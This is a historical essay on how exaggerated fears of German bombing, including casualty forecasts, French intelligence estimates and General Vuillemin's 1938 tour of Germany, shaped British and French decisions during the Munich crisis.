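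The Home Office first used the rate of 72 at the end of 1938, so it cannot have frightened anyone before Munich, but its adoption shows how officials treated evidence. They quickly accepted a high figure that seemed to confirm the old one, and Titmuss could not tell from the files whether anyone had given weight to the low figure that followed. Reports on morale were treated similarly. Psychiatrists sometimes cited Spain when they warned of mass neurosis, but a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona told the Ministry of Health in May 1939 that acute cases had not markedly increased.

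The Spanish Civil War also provided evidence for better protection. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had sat on a Cabinet committee on aerial defence in the 1920s, visited Spain during the war. His *ARP* (1938) called for deep shelters, which would have lowered the casualty rate that planners treated as fixed.

### What the Blitz did

Germany began its sustained bombing of London in September 1940 and raided British cities heavily until May 1941. The table compares the 1937 forecast with the official totals for 1940 and 1941. The tonnages come from Titmuss's appendix *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45*. The casualty figures come from *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* and exclude Northern Ireland.

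| | Tons of bombs | Killed | Killed and injured | Casualties per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 60 days | 36,000 | 600,000 | 1,800,000 | 50 |
| Whole country, 1940–41 | 57,046 | 43,685 | about 183,500 | 3 |
| London region, 1940–41 | 8,200 | 20,083 | about 93,100 | 11 |

Over two years Germany dropped more bombs on Britain than the planners had expected in sixty days, but killed about a fourteenth as many people as they had forecast. Many of those bombs fell in open country, so the national rate of 3 a ton is too low to compare with a forecast about cities. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss puts the rate for high explosive dropped on London and other large cities at night between 15 and 20. The table's London figure of 11 is lower, partly because the tonnage includes incendiaries and oil bombs.

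The tonnages are uncertain. British officials estimated them mostly from the number of German sorties, and German claims for several heavy raids were about 2.7 times higher. German figures on HyperWar give 18,800 tons of high explosive aimed at London in 71 major night raids, more than twice the British estimate of what fell there. By 14 November the Luftwaffe had made 57 of those raids, averaging about 240 tons each. Even on German figures, this was less than half of the 600 tons a day in the forecast, although the Luftwaffe was flying from bases in France and the Low Countries that it did not have in 1938.

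Titmuss names the casualty rate as the chief error. By the British figure for the tonnage dropped on London, the forecast was 4.4 times too high on both tonnage and casualties per ton. By the German figure, it was too high by a factor of less than two on tonnage and ten on casualties per ton, which supports Titmuss more strongly.

The Blitz is an imperfect test of what would have happened in 1938. By 1940 Britain had shelters, a working evacuation scheme and far better air defences, and Titmuss allows that these may explain part of the gap between forecast and actual casualties. The use of night bombing explains little of it, because although day raids caused about 50% more casualties per ton, the Air Staff had based its forecast of fifty casualties a ton on night raids. A surprise attack on an unprepared London in September 1938 might have caused more than 20 casualties a ton, though from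 far fewer tons of bombs.

### Which errors mattered most in 1938

The daily tonnage was itself based on several guesses, so the forecast for a war in September 1938 could go wrong in five places.

| Factor | Planners' assumption | Comparison | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 1,710, by April 1939 | 1,128 in September 1938 | 1.5 times |
| Bomb load | 1.3 tons each | About 1 ton for a Heinkel He 111 flying from Germany | 1.3 times |
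| Sorties | The same effort every day for 60 days | German planners expected to lose half their bombers each month | Up to 1.8 times |
| Casualties per ton | 50 | 15 to 20 in the Blitz | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| Intention | Two-thirds of the bombers sent against Britain | German plans committed them to Czechoslovakia and the western front | No meaningful ratio |

The figure for sorties assumes that Germany replaced none of its losses, so the real error was probably smaller. Even using that figure, the first three errors together multiply the result by between three and four, roughly as much as the casualty rate does alone. The first row does not show that the Air Staff underestimated the total force while overestimating the share of bombers in it. Germany had 2,999 combat aircraft by the end of September 1938, already more than the 2,520 the Air Staff had forecast for the following April.

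Germany's intentions mattered more than any of these factors, because the number of bombers it owned made no difference to Londoners if it sent none to London. Germany had no plan for a knock-out blow.

At the standard casualty rate, the official worst case of 945 tons of bombs in a day meant about 47,000 casualties. The He 111s nearest Britain could have carried 270 tons, which would have killed or injured some 4,000 to 5,400 people at the casualty rates of the Blitz, about a tenth of the forecast.

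German exaggeration could have influenced the first two rows, since Germany boasted about the size of its air force and showed off aircraft that outperformed the ones in service. It may also have indirectly influenced beliefs about Germany's intentions, because a government that makes threats encourages others to believe it will carry them out. It did not affect the casualty rate, which British officers had worked out in 1924, before the Nazis took power. Planners would still have multiplied by fifty if Germany had published an accurate count of its bombers in 1938. The belief that a bombed population would panic was as old as the casualty rate.

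### Preparing for the blow in September 1938

Because officials feared panic as much as injury, some of their first plans were for keeping public order. In 1931 a committee on evacuation proposed a police cordon around London to prevent a disorderly flight from the city. From December 1937 until the Munich crisis, the head of the London police was asking for about 17,000 regular troops, in addition to 20,000 reserve constables, to control the exodus and prevent panic at stations.

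At four in the afternoon on 14 September 1938, the day before Chamberlain flew to Berchtesgaden, the Ministry of Health called the secretaries of London's hospitals to a meeting at six. An official told them to send their civilian patients away, crowd in extra beds and prepare for a very large number of casualties, and repeatedly insisted that all this was secret, according to a Lords debate in Hansard (1938).

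In December 1938 R. H. Bernays, a junior health minister, claimed that the clearance of hospital wards could have begun at twelve hours' notice, according to the Auckland Star's *400,000 Beds for Air Raid Casualties* (1938). That may have been true of the order to clear them, but the British Geriatrics Society's *As we once were* relates that the crisis made the ministry realise it did not know how many hospital beds the country had. By February 1939 the government had plans to find about 200,000 beds in the first day of an emergency and another 100,000 later (Hansard, 1939), less than a third of the lowest estimate of need.

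Evacuation was at a similar stage. In July 1938 a committee under Sir John Anderson had recommended a voluntary scheme in which schoolchildren and mothers of infants would go first and stay in private homes. On 26 September a press cable from London described timetables for moving 3.5 million Londoners within 72 hours, and plans to send away 500,000 schoolchildren in a few hours. Moving people by train was easier than preparing places to receive them. According to *Child evacuees in the Second World War* (2019), on the British government's history blog, most of the planning was finished in the summer of 1939, so many of those Londoners might have arrived in places that were not ready for them.

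Gas masks were the one thing Britain had in quantity. In April 1938 the United Press Association's *Gas-Masks for Britons* reported 30 million in store, with factories making another 500,000 a week. On 24 September, while Chamberlain was at Godesberg, the Home Office asked local authorities to start handing them out. The official history of civil defence, quoted in *Keep Calm and Carry One*, a study of the gas mask case, called the masks people's "first visible, personal proof of the threat". The next day, the fitting of masks and the digging of trenches in parks went on until late at night. The *Daily Mail*, quoted in Airminded's *Monday, 26 September 1938* (2008), predicted that the day would go down in history as "A.R.P. Sunday" (for air raid precautions).

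The gas masks were ready because the government had prioritised defence against gas. It had studied the subject for years but had been unwilling to pay for research into the effects of high explosive and incendiary bombs. Germany never dropped gas on Britain, but its high explosive bombs damaged far more houses per ton than the planners had expected. By June 1941 bombing had made about 2.25 million people homeless, and the authorities had hardly prepared for this.

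## French fears and General Vuillemin's visit to Germany

In September 1938 France had more to fear from German bombers than Britain did. Paris lies about 200 miles from the Saar, on the German border, so the bombers could have reached it without crossing a neutral country and with heavier loads than they could carry to London. The Luftwaffe's war orders included attacks on the French air force, but no bombing campaign against London.

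### The air force as Paris saw it

French factories could not have replaced heavy losses. HistoryNet puts their existing capacity at 540 aircraft a year, about a tenth of what Germany built in 1938, and says France had no modern fighters available for its defence. French fighter squadrons flew aircraft such as the Dewoitine 510, which had an open cockpit and a fixed undercarriage.

France was in trouble partly because it had started rearming too early. In 1934 its Air Ministry ordered large numbers of aircraft that were out of date within a few years, and many were still in the squadrons in 1938. The industry was also slow to move from workshop methods to mass production. Minutes of the French Senate's air committee from the later 1930s show how one supplier could hold up the whole fighter programme. The engine maker Hispano-Suiza had promised 400 engines for May, but one senator said it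 was making barely 150 of its main type. Another, who had visited the works, found only partial assembly lines and asked for a bigger plant, more machine tools and more workers. He thought even 400 engines would not be enough.

*D'une guerre à l'autre, quelle stratégie pour l'aviation militaire française*, a French military study of 1918 to 1940, lists the aircraft industry's failings and late rearmament among the causes of the defeat of 1940. It argues that bad doctrine alone cannot explain the defeat.

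For some years the weakness in the air had not seemed fatal, because French plans relied on the army. Jacobsen, Levine and Schwabe (1985), in *Contingency Plans for War in Western Europe, 1920-1940*, describe the war that French generals expected. France would stop a German attack, hold its front while it and its allies built up their resources, and only then attack. The Maginot Line, a belt of fortifications along the German border, was meant to secure the first stage. In 1937 there was still confidence in Paris that anti-aircraft guns behind the line would hold off German aircraft too, although bombers could cross the line in minutes or fly round it.

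By the start of 1938 French ministers were looking abroad for aircraft. In January the foreign minister, Yvon Delbos, told the American ambassador, Bullitt, that Prime Minister Camille Chautemps was thinking of a firm order for a fixed number of American aircraft a month, to rise steeply if war came. Bullitt reported this in a cable of 25 January, *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*. The Neutrality Act was an obstacle because it restricted American arms shipments to countries at war, but the French kept trying. The State Department's *Efforts by the French Government to purchase airplanes and airplane parts* lists twenty documents from January to October 1938, seventeen of them from before General Vuillemin's visit to Germany in August.

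French officials assessed their own air force accurately but greatly overestimated Germany's. HistoryNet gives the French intelligence estimates that Lindbergh heard in Paris at about the time of the Munich conference.

| | French intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in 1938 | 6,000 modern, plus 2,000 to 3,000 older | 2,999 first-line on 30 September, without transports |
| Aircraft a year | Capacity for 24,000 | 5,235 built in 1938 |

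The comparison is a little unfair to the French. Their total may have included trainers and reserves, and their production figure was for German industry's capacity, which is always higher than its output. Even so, Germany did not build 24,000 aircraft in a year until 1943.

Jacobsen and his co-authors find that French estimates of German armaments were excessively high both before and after Hitler took power in 1933, so the overestimates began while Germany was still hiding its weapons. In their account, these estimates also narrowed French policy. If Germany was overwhelmingly strong, a limited response was pointless, and the only alternative to inaction was total war. French mobilisation plans also allowed the country only to call up more or less its entire army or to do nothing.

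### The visit of August 1938

Joseph Vuillemin became chief of the French air staff in February 1938. He was 54 and had been a bomber pilot in the First World War, with seven aerial victories. In 1920 he had made the first flight across the Sahara. In 1940 the British air attaché in Paris named him among senior officers who had been very brave pilots but lacked the education to command large formations.

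Phillips notes in *Eighty years ago* that the German invitation was long-standing, but the visit fell in the week when Germany began large army manoeuvres that alarmed much of Europe. Vuillemin landed at Staaken, near Berlin, on Tuesday 16 August. NIOD's press photograph *General Vuillemin arrived in Berlin* (1938) shows him with Erhard Milch, the French ambassador André François-Poncet and General d'Astier. According to the caption, the visit was to include a tour of German air force sites and aircraft factories.

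Germany publicised this visit, unlike Lindbergh's. UFA's newsreel *Tonwoche №415* (1938), which dates the visit to 16–21 August, showed cinema audiences the guard of honour, both countries' flags and anthems, and people greeting the general's motorcade. It also covered a visit by the Italian air marshal Italo Balbo and a German aircraft's 25-hour flight from Berlin to New York. The flight was impressive, but it did not show what German bombers could do, because the aircraft was an airliner with extra fuel tanks, as The Spectator's *The German Transatlantic Flight* (1938) explained.

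Public accounts of General Vuillemin's visit were friendly. According to the Press Association's *Fears in Berlin*, German newspapers called his arrival reassuring, and people in Paris hoped it might lead to an agreement to limit the two air forces. The Spectator welcomed the warm reception but thought the talk of a pact had little substance.

Accounts of the tour mention the Heinkel works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, and the Messerschmitt works at Augsburg. They also describe two tricks. In one, the Luftwaffe moved the same aircraft from airfield to airfield ahead of the general, so that he counted them more than once. In the other, a German pilot flew him in a slow aircraft, near its stalling speed, while a Heinkel He 100 fighter flew past at full throttle. After they landed, Milch supposedly asked Ernst Udet how mass production was going, and Udet replied that a second assembly line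 was ready and a third would follow within two weeks.

No such production lines existed. The He 100 was the experimental type in which Udet had set his speed record in June. Heinkel built only about two dozen, and the Luftwaffe never adopted it. If the conversation took place, it contained the plainest lie of the bluff, because it presented an experimental aircraft as a fighter in mass production.

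Neither story rests on good evidence. Both appear in postwar books, and the exchange between Milch and Udet reads like an anecdote that has been retold many times. The fly-past is more believable, since the aircraft existed and Germany had already given it a false identity once. Moving aircraft around to fool an airman as experienced as Vuillemin would have been riskier, because he or his staff might have noted their markings. A normal tour of good squadrons and busy factories would have impressed him anyway, without showing him the grounded bombers and crew shortages that weakened the Luftwaffe that August.

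Vuillemin did not show his German hosts that he was frightened, though he was less composed with his own side. In the usual account, Göring asked him what France would do if Germany attacked Czechoslovakia, and he answered that France would keep its word.

### One week, two weeks or two months

Accounts differ on how long Vuillemin thought his air force would last. Phillips writes, without citing a document, that Vuillemin told Paris it would barely survive a week of fighting. In his memoirs, Paul Stehlin, who worked for the French air attaché in Berlin, remembered Vuillemin telling François-Poncet that if war came at the end of September, there would not be a French aircraft left after a fortnight.

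The general's other forecasts help explain the confusion. On 15 March, three days after German troops entered Austria, he had already warned the committee that co-ordinated French defence of annihilation in fifteen days. On 26 September he gave the air minister, Guy La Chambre, a more exact prediction in writing.

| Date | Vuillemin's forecast | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 1938 | Annihilation in fifteen days | Defence committee, Paris |
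| August 1938 | No aircraft left after a fortnight (Stehlin) | François-Poncet |
| August 1938 | Barely a week of survival (Phillips) | Paris |
| 26 September 1938 | 40% lost after one month, 64% after two | La Chambre |

Vuillemin more likely said a fortnight than a week, because he had also said a fortnight in March. He probably meant it more as a figure of speech than as a calculation. The September forecast does look like a calculation, since an air force that loses 40 per cent of its strength in one month and 40 per cent of the remainder in the next loses 64 per cent in total (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64). On that estimate, more than a third of the French air force would have survived two months of war.

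German planners expected to lose half of their bombers and fighters every month, a worse rate than Vuillemin had forecast in writing for the French, though Germany could build several times as many replacements as France. Ministers who had heard only what the general said in conversation would not have known that the two sides' forecasts were so close.

The campaign of 1940 provides a rough check on the French fears of 1938. French airmen, who by then had many modern fighters, fought for six weeks against a Luftwaffe much larger than it had been in 1938, and France still had an air force at the armistice.

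Vuillemin's fear of retaliation outlasted any effect of the German tour. In June 1940, after Italy had entered the war, the RAF tried to send bombers from southern France against Italian targets. Lorries blocked the runway, and the British heard that Vuillemin had ordered them there because he feared Italian reprisals. If so, he feared retaliation without having been taken on a tour of Italian factories. He may also have had a practical reason for gloom in 1938, since saying that he could manage would not have helped his case for more aircraft. That March, the French government had adopted a plan for some 2,600 first-line aircraft by the spring of 1940.

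### Bonnet, Daladier and the talks in London

Even after Vuillemin's return, Georges Bonnet, foreign minister since April, did not treat German air power as a conclusive reason to surrender. On 12 September, a few hours before Hitler spoke at Nuremberg, Bonnet told the American ambassador, Bullitt, that the outlook had improved. He believed that a British declaration the day before had made clear to Hitler that invading Czechoslovakia meant immediate war with both Britain and France. Bullitt cabled that Bonnet was still unsure whether Hitler trusted the "overwhelming superiority of his air force" enough to risk such a war. The telegram's American editors think the declaration Bonnet meant was a warning that the British ambassador in Berlin had orders to give Hitler but never delivered.

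By the next day he had lost his nerve. Sir Eric Phipps, the British ambassador in Paris, reported that Bonnet now wanted peace on any terms. Bonnet told him that Lindbergh had come back from Germany horrified, that the Germans had 8,000 military aircraft and could build 1,500 a month, and that they would wipe out French and British towns.

In those twenty-four hours Hitler had made his speech, riots had broken out in the Sudetenland, and war had come to look close, but the air balance had not changed. Bonnet's numbers are also odd. His production figure was about twice the highest that Lindbergh had given in his journal four days earlier. His total of 8,000 aircraft resembled the French intelligence estimate, so he may have attributed French figures to a famous American. He may also have misheard, or Lindbergh may have talked more freely than he wrote. In any case, when Bonnet wanted to frighten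 the British, he cited an outsider rather than his own air chief.

Édouard Daladier was both prime minister and minister of defence, so he knew Vuillemin's opinion at least as well as Bonnet did. He went to London with Bonnet on 18 September, and the British and French governments agreed that Czechoslovakia should give up its mainly German districts. Airminded's *Monday, 19 September 1938* reproduces the *Manchester Guardian*'s headline, which announced complete agreement at midnight.

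A week later, after Hitler had raised his demands at Godesberg, Daladier took a harder line. On their second visit, the French told the British that France would fulfil its obligations if German troops crossed the Czechoslovak border. Bonnet told the American ambassador on 26 September that these talks had been most satisfactory. He said the British had promised immediate naval and air support but were reluctant to introduce conscription. General Maurice Gamelin, the head of the French army, joined the talks that day. He admitted that France was inferior in the air but was fairly confident about what his army could do.

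Bonnet's own wishes had not changed. The ambassador mentioned a Polish diplomat's remark that Czechoslovakia, with its frontiers closed, was shut in a bottle and would suffocate unless it gave in to its neighbours. Bonnet replied that this might be the best solution, because it "would not entail war". He added that a hundred deputies from the centre parties had just told him they did not want France to fight. In the ambassador's account, Bonnet never mentions German bombers. Bullitt concluded that Daladier had forced Bonnet to take a firm line and that Bonnet still wanted peace at any price.

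### Whether the display broke French nerve

One view is that Germany's displays caused leaders in Paris to lose their nerve during these weeks. Phillips says Vuillemin's report added to the belief in London and Paris that the democracies could not resist. Gordon (2018) argues in *Long Term Deception* that by the time of Munich the British and French governments overestimated the German armed forces, partly because they believed demonstrations that German officials had carefully managed. He says only that inflated estimates may have made ministers reluctant to use force.

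The historians Robert J. Young and Peter Jackson attribute much less influence to the display. In their view, the French air force was weak, Vuillemin was a pessimist before he went to Germany, and politicians who opposed war for other reasons found the air threat a useful argument. Young titled an article on the subject *The Use and Abuse of Fear*. Jackson's *France and the Nazi Menace* (2000) examines how intelligence about German intentions and capabilities affected French policy, according to the University of Glasgow's *Appeasement and the Road to War to 1939*.

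The dates support Young and Jackson. French ministers were trying to buy American aircraft seven months before the visit, and Vuillemin predicted annihilation five months before it. Daladier was also readier to fight on 26 September than on the 18th, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse in August. The tour may have confirmed what the general already believed, and it gave him the authority of an eyewitness. That was of some use to the German deception, but less than changing his mind would have been.

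The cabinet was divided. Ministers Paul Reynaud and Georges Mandel faced the same threat of bombing as Bonnet but wanted to stand by Czechoslovakia. Jacobsen and his co-authors also find that war planning in the 1930s depended most on available money and manpower, and comparatively little on estimates of the enemy. France had cut military service to one year in the late 1920s and trimmed its spending in the Depression. It would have found an offensive against Germany difficult in 1938 even with a better air force.

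This does not make the air threat a mere pretext. Jean Monnet, a French businessman whom Daladier sent to buy aircraft in the United States, recalled Daladier saying after the Munich agreement that it would not have happened if France had had three or four thousand aircraft. Daladier wanted American aircraft at the time, so he had a reason to put all the blame on the lack of them. But events in 1939 give his claim some support. According to the State Department, La Chambre told the Americans that year that French fighters were now good and numerous enough to make daylight raids on Paris and other cities very risky for the Germans. That September, France went to war over Poland.

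The better fighters were only part of the explanation, because much else had changed by then, including the German occupation of Prague in March 1939 and Britain's decision to introduce conscription. But once France had these aircraft, Daladier led the country into the war, while Bonnet was still trying to arrange another conference through Mussolini in the first days of September 1939.

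## Britain's decision and how much air fear counted

British ministers took two decisions in September 1938. On 19 September the Cabinet agreed that Czechoslovakia should give up its mainly German districts. The following week, after Hitler had raised his demands at Godesberg, the Cabinet had to decide whether to fight over how and when he took those districts. Fear of bombing probably influenced the second decision more than the first.

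### What the Chiefs of Staff advised

Soon after German troops entered Austria, Chamberlain asked the Chiefs of Staff what a German attack on Czechoslovakia would mean for Britain. Grimwood describes their answer of 21 March 1938. Britain could send only two divisions to the Continent, both seriously short of modern equipment. Fighter Command could mobilise 27 squadrons, 20 of them with obsolete or obsolescent aircraft. Britain had 252 three-inch anti-aircraft guns and none of the newer, heavier types. The Chiefs also warned that Germany might turn its whole air force on Britain.

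The Chiefs' main conclusion, however, was that no pressure by sea, land or air could stop Germany from overrunning Bohemia, the western part of Czechoslovakia. Britain would then have to fight a long war to restore the country, and the Chiefs thought it more than probable that Italy and Japan would use the opportunity to seize what they wanted.

The Chiefs credited Czechoslovakia with 17 infantry and 4 cavalry divisions, using information from 1933 to 1935. Historians whom Grimwood cites put the mobilised army of 1938 at 35 or even 42 divisions, against 47 that Germany could send against it. On 3 September the British military attaché in Prague reported that Czech morale was high and that the army could hold out alone for a long time. Chamberlain preferred the gloomier view of the attaché in Berlin, who had barely seen the Czechoslovak army. On 14 September the Chiefs updated their figures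 but repeated their conclusion. They underrated a possible ally's army in the same months that the Air Staff was exaggerating the German bomber threat. Both errors made war look less attractive.

Chamberlain had made up his mind before the March paper was finished. In a letter to his sister dated 20 March, which Murray quotes, he wrote that "you have only to look at the map" to see that France and Britain could not save Czechoslovakia. He had therefore given up any idea of guaranteeing it. He may already have known what the Chiefs would say, since he had asked them for the paper. But he gave geography as his reason and didn't mention bombers in that passage.

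The clearest military argument for delay came six months later from General Hastings Ismay, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence. In *Conclusion of Note from General Ismay to the British Cabinet*, Ismay (1938) accepted that absorbing Czechoslovakia would strengthen Germany on land and that Germany might keep its lead in bombers. But he believed Britain could catch up, or at least greatly narrow the gap, in defence against air attack. He saw bombing as Germany's only chance of a quick victory, so he thought better defences would protect Britain from its greatest danger and might deter Germany from trying. Ismay concluded that "time is in our favour" and that if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months.

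Ismay weighed a gain in the air against a loss on land but quantified neither. His note is dated 20 September, the day after the Cabinet had agreed to the transfer of the Sudetenland, so it came too late to influence that first decision.

### The Cabinet accepts the transfer

No minister mentions an attack from the air in *Conclusions of a Meeting of the Cabinet* (1938), the British Cabinet's minutes for 19 September. Chamberlain reported on the previous day's talks with Daladier and Bonnet, and most of the discussion was about the condition the French had set. They would press Czechoslovakia to give up territory only if Britain joined in guaranteeing what was left of it.

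Several ministers disliked the plan. Leslie Hore-Belisha, the war secretary, doubted that the reduced Czechoslovakia could survive and saw no way for Britain to defend it. He feared that the plan was only "a postponement of the evil day". Alfred Duff Cooper, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the navy minister), recognised that this was a strong objection, but he found the prospect of war so appalling that he thought postponement was right.

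Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, also had considerable misgivings about the guarantee. He supported it because its terms were limited and because Czechoslovakia would have to become neutral and give up its military treaties. He also thought any delay in reaching agreement with France would have been disastrous. Chamberlain admitted it was hard to see how Britain could carry out the guarantee, and said its main value would be as a deterrent.

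The minutes of that morning's Cabinet meeting are some evidence, though not strong evidence, that ministers could have agreed to the transfer without the air threat. Several of them needed persuading, and nobody seems to have cited the Luftwaffe to persuade them. But Cabinet minutes are summaries, and these ministers had heard about the danger of bombing for years. The Ministry of Health had told London's hospitals to prepare for mass casualties only five days earlier, and Duff Cooper may well have been thinking of air raids when he called war appalling.

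### The flight up the Thames

Chamberlain came back from Godesberg on 24 September and reported to the Cabinet that afternoon. He said he had flown up the river over London and imagined a German bomber on the same course. He had asked himself how much protection the government could give to the thousands of homes below. According to the minutes, which Grimwood quotes, he felt that the government was "in no position to justify waging war today".

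This document connects the fear of bombing with the decision more directly than any other. Chamberlain raised that fear while urging his colleagues to accept Hitler's new terms.

Chamberlain had another argument for accepting them. That evening Malcolm MacDonald, the colonial secretary, described the Cabinet meeting to the London representatives of the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Commonwealth. According to the *Note of Meeting of U.K. and Dominions Representatives* (1938), Chamberlain was convinced Hitler's aims were limited and mainly racial, and he hoped settling the Czechoslovak problem would lead to a general European settlement. The published extracts from MacDonald's account do not mention the imagined bomber.

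Chamberlain apparently believed both that Hitler wanted only the districts where Germans lived and that nobody could defend London against air attack. Either belief could have led him to the same policy. The first implied that a war to stop Hitler was unnecessary, even if the Luftwaffe was weak, and the second implied that war was unwise, even if Hitler wanted much more.

Halifax supported Chamberlain on 24 September but had changed his mind by the next morning. Sir Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had argued with him late that night, and Halifax told Cadogan he had hardly slept. At the Cabinet on 25 September, Halifax said he could no longer support pressing the Czechs to accept Hitler's terms. He said Hitler had given nothing and was dictating terms as though he had won a war without having to fight. If the Czechs refused and France went to their aid, he thought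 Britain should go in with France. Chamberlain passed him a note across the table calling the change a horrible blow.

Halifax had changed his view of Hitler and of what Britain could honourably ask of the Czechs, though no new estimate of German air strength had arrived overnight.

The Cabinet sat for much of that day, and press reports in Papers Past named Duff Cooper, Hore-Belisha and Walter Elliot as opponents of the Godesberg terms. Elliot was minister of health, and his department was planning for enormous numbers of air raid casualties. His reported opposition suggests that expecting mass death was not enough to make a minister accept Hitler's terms.

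The Cabinet rejected the terms. On 26 September the Foreign Office announced that if Germany attacked Czechoslovakia and France came to its aid, Britain would certainly stand by France. The navy mobilised on the 28th. Ministers who expected terrible raids on London were therefore reluctantly preparing to risk them.

Chamberlain was still looking for a way to avoid war. Ferguson (2006) argues in *The Pity of Peace* that Chamberlain played down every attempt to show Hitler that Britain was resolved to fight, including Halifax's. He had some support from Berlin, where Sir Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador, insisted to the Americans that Hitler was not bluffing, according to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian. When Hitler proposed the Munich conference, Chamberlain accepted at once. The agreement gave Germany nearly everything Hitler had demanded at Godesberg.

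Duff Cooper resigned and, in his Commons speech on 3 October (Hansard, 1938), complained that the country had drifted towards war for four weeks and "never said, until the last moment" that it was prepared to fight. Hitler had meanwhile been receiving assurances that it would not. Cooper's complaint was about how Hitler would have responded to a clear warning, and counting German bombers could not answer that question.

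### Air fear as a main cause

Uri Bialer made the fullest case that air fear mattered in his 1980 book on British politics from 1932 to 1939. Airminded's *The Shadow of the Bomber* (2005), a review of the book, quotes his finding that fear of air attack had "a material influence" on defence and foreign policy. Bialer found that ministers and officials largely shared the public's fear. By the start of 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence expected Germany to open any future war with a knock-out blow. In Bialer's account, years of such warnings had limited what ministers thought they could do by the time of Munich.

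Chamberlain had held this fear for years. In February 1935, when he was chancellor, he told the same committee that a hostile country might think it could settle accounts by "one single terrific knock-out blow" on a vital spot. According to Grimwood's account of the meeting, Sir Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, the head of the army, said that people must not exaggerate the danger and that he could not believe an air attack would paralyse the country. Sir Edward Ellington of the Air Staff replied that a day's bombing could not paralyse a country but might deal it a blow from which it could not recover. Ramsay MacDonald, then prime minister, worried about civilian panic.

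This exchange took place a month before Hitler claimed air parity. It suggests that Chamberlain's fear of a knock-out blow predated the 1938 crisis and did not come from German displays. Germans did try to increase such fears during the crisis. Ferguson describes Göring's empty threat to Henderson that the Luftwaffe would leave little of London standing.

Bialer's argument is most persuasive about decisions taken before 1938. Because ministers feared bombing, they put the RAF ahead of the army. They also planned for the army to spend more on anti-aircraft guns than on the force it might send to the Continent. By 1938 Britain therefore had little to offer France on land, and the Chiefs of Staff could truthfully say that it had no way to save Czechoslovakia. Fear of air attack had helped create the military weakness that ministers later cited as a separate reason for avoiding war.

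But the fear was not the only reason for the small army. As Ferguson points out, Chamberlain also favoured air power because it looked cheaper, and the Treasury cut the army's requests to protect the economy. The fear also led people to different policies. The Air Ministry used it to argue for a strong bomber force, while the Foreign Office at first wanted disarmament. Pacifists and supporters of rearmament described the destruction of London in much the same terms. Bialer shows convincingly that people in government were afraid, but it is harder to show that fear made them choose concessions over, say, an alliance with the Soviet Union.

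### Buying time to rearm

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that historians have misunderstood the purpose of British appeasement. They distinguish three purposes of concessions: removing the other side's grievances for good, dealing with a lesser threat in order to concentrate on a greater one, and gaining time to rearm and find allies. In their view, Britain was mainly trying to gain time. British leaders understood the Nazi danger and did not expect to avoid war for ever. They believed that the military balance had turned in Germany's favour by 1936 and that rearmament would turn it back by the end of the decade.

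Several documents fit this account. Ferguson, who rejects the policy, cites a military planning paper of July 1936 that favoured an understanding with Germany to postpone the danger. He also cites Sir Robert Vansittart, who wrote in December 1936 that the Foreign Office had to hold the situation until at least 1939. Ismay made the same case in military terms in his note, and Duff Cooper accepted postponement on 19 September. *What's the context* (2013), on the British government's history blog, likewise describes a policy of refusing to say whether Britain would fight while "buying time for rearmament".

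This reading fits Chamberlain himself less well. Grimwood argues that he meant to prevent war, not merely postpone it. On 19 March 1939, four days after German troops entered Prague, Chamberlain still wrote to his family, "I never accept the view that war is inevitable." After Munich he pushed ahead with fighters, anti-aircraft guns and civil defence, but until the spring of 1939 he opposed conscription and his critics' proposal for a ministry of supply to organise arms production. He would probably have accepted both sooner if he had been sure that war was coming.

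In *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*, Peden surveys the historians' arguments and cites James Levy's intermediate position, that the policy was meant first to prevent war and only secondarily to delay it. This fits Chamberlain's letters and his choices about rearmament. Ripsman and Levy's version better fits the views of Ismay and Vansittart, and those of Duff Cooper on 19 September. Barros, Imlay and colleagues soon replied to Ripsman and Levy's article in *Correspondence* (2009).

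The effects of the delay cannot show what ministers intended in September 1938, because they could have sought time and been wrong about its value. Ferguson thinks they were wrong. Germany also used the year to rearm, and Britain lost about £150 million in gold between April and September 1938 and as much again in the months after Munich. By July 1939 its gold reserves were down to £500 million, and it was losing £20 million a month. Grimwood adds that Germany took enough equipment from Czechoslovakia for fifteen infantry divisions, and that Czech tanks equipped three more armoured divisions in 1940. However, British air defence improved greatly during the delay, as Ismay had predicted.

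The buying-time reading also conflicts less with Bialer's than it seems to, because Ismay wanted time chiefly because of the bombers. If the government had known that the Luftwaffe could not deliver a knock-out blow from German bases, he would have expected much less gain from waiting, and the loss of the Czechoslovak army would have mattered more. On his own reasoning, better air intelligence could have reversed the advice.

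### The wish for peace and for a settlement

Murray gives the air threat less weight than the memory of the First World War and the wish to settle German grievances. Chamberlain hated war for personal as well as political reasons. Grimwood traces this hatred back to at least December 1917, when Chamberlain's young cousin Norman died on active service in France. Keith Feiling, Chamberlain's first biographer, drew on the prime minister's private papers and stressed Chamberlain's belief that he could not ask Britons to die to keep German speakers inside Czechoslovakia. Many people in Britain also thought the Treaty of Versailles had been unfair to Germany.

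A. J. P. Taylor went further in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961). As Peden summarises him, Taylor held that Chamberlain acted out of concern for the rights of German speakers, not because of military weakness or fear of air attack. Taylor wrote before the government opened its Cabinet papers. The minutes of 24 September make his denial hard to defend, because Chamberlain himself raised the danger to London, in private, as a reason not to fight.

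A more moderate version of Taylor's argument is persuasive. Chamberlain's private reason for abandoning Czechoslovakia in March was its position on the map. In September he told the Cabinet that he believed Hitler's aims were limited, and the historian Alastair Parker, whom Peden also discusses, found that he chose conciliation over resistance whenever he had a choice. With these views, he would probably have sought a settlement over the Sudetenland even without the threat of German bombers. He disliked the thought of air raids, but he also thought the quarrel was not worth a war. In his broadcast of 27 September he called it horrible and incredible that people in Britain should be digging trenches and trying on gas masks because of a quarrel in a far-away country.

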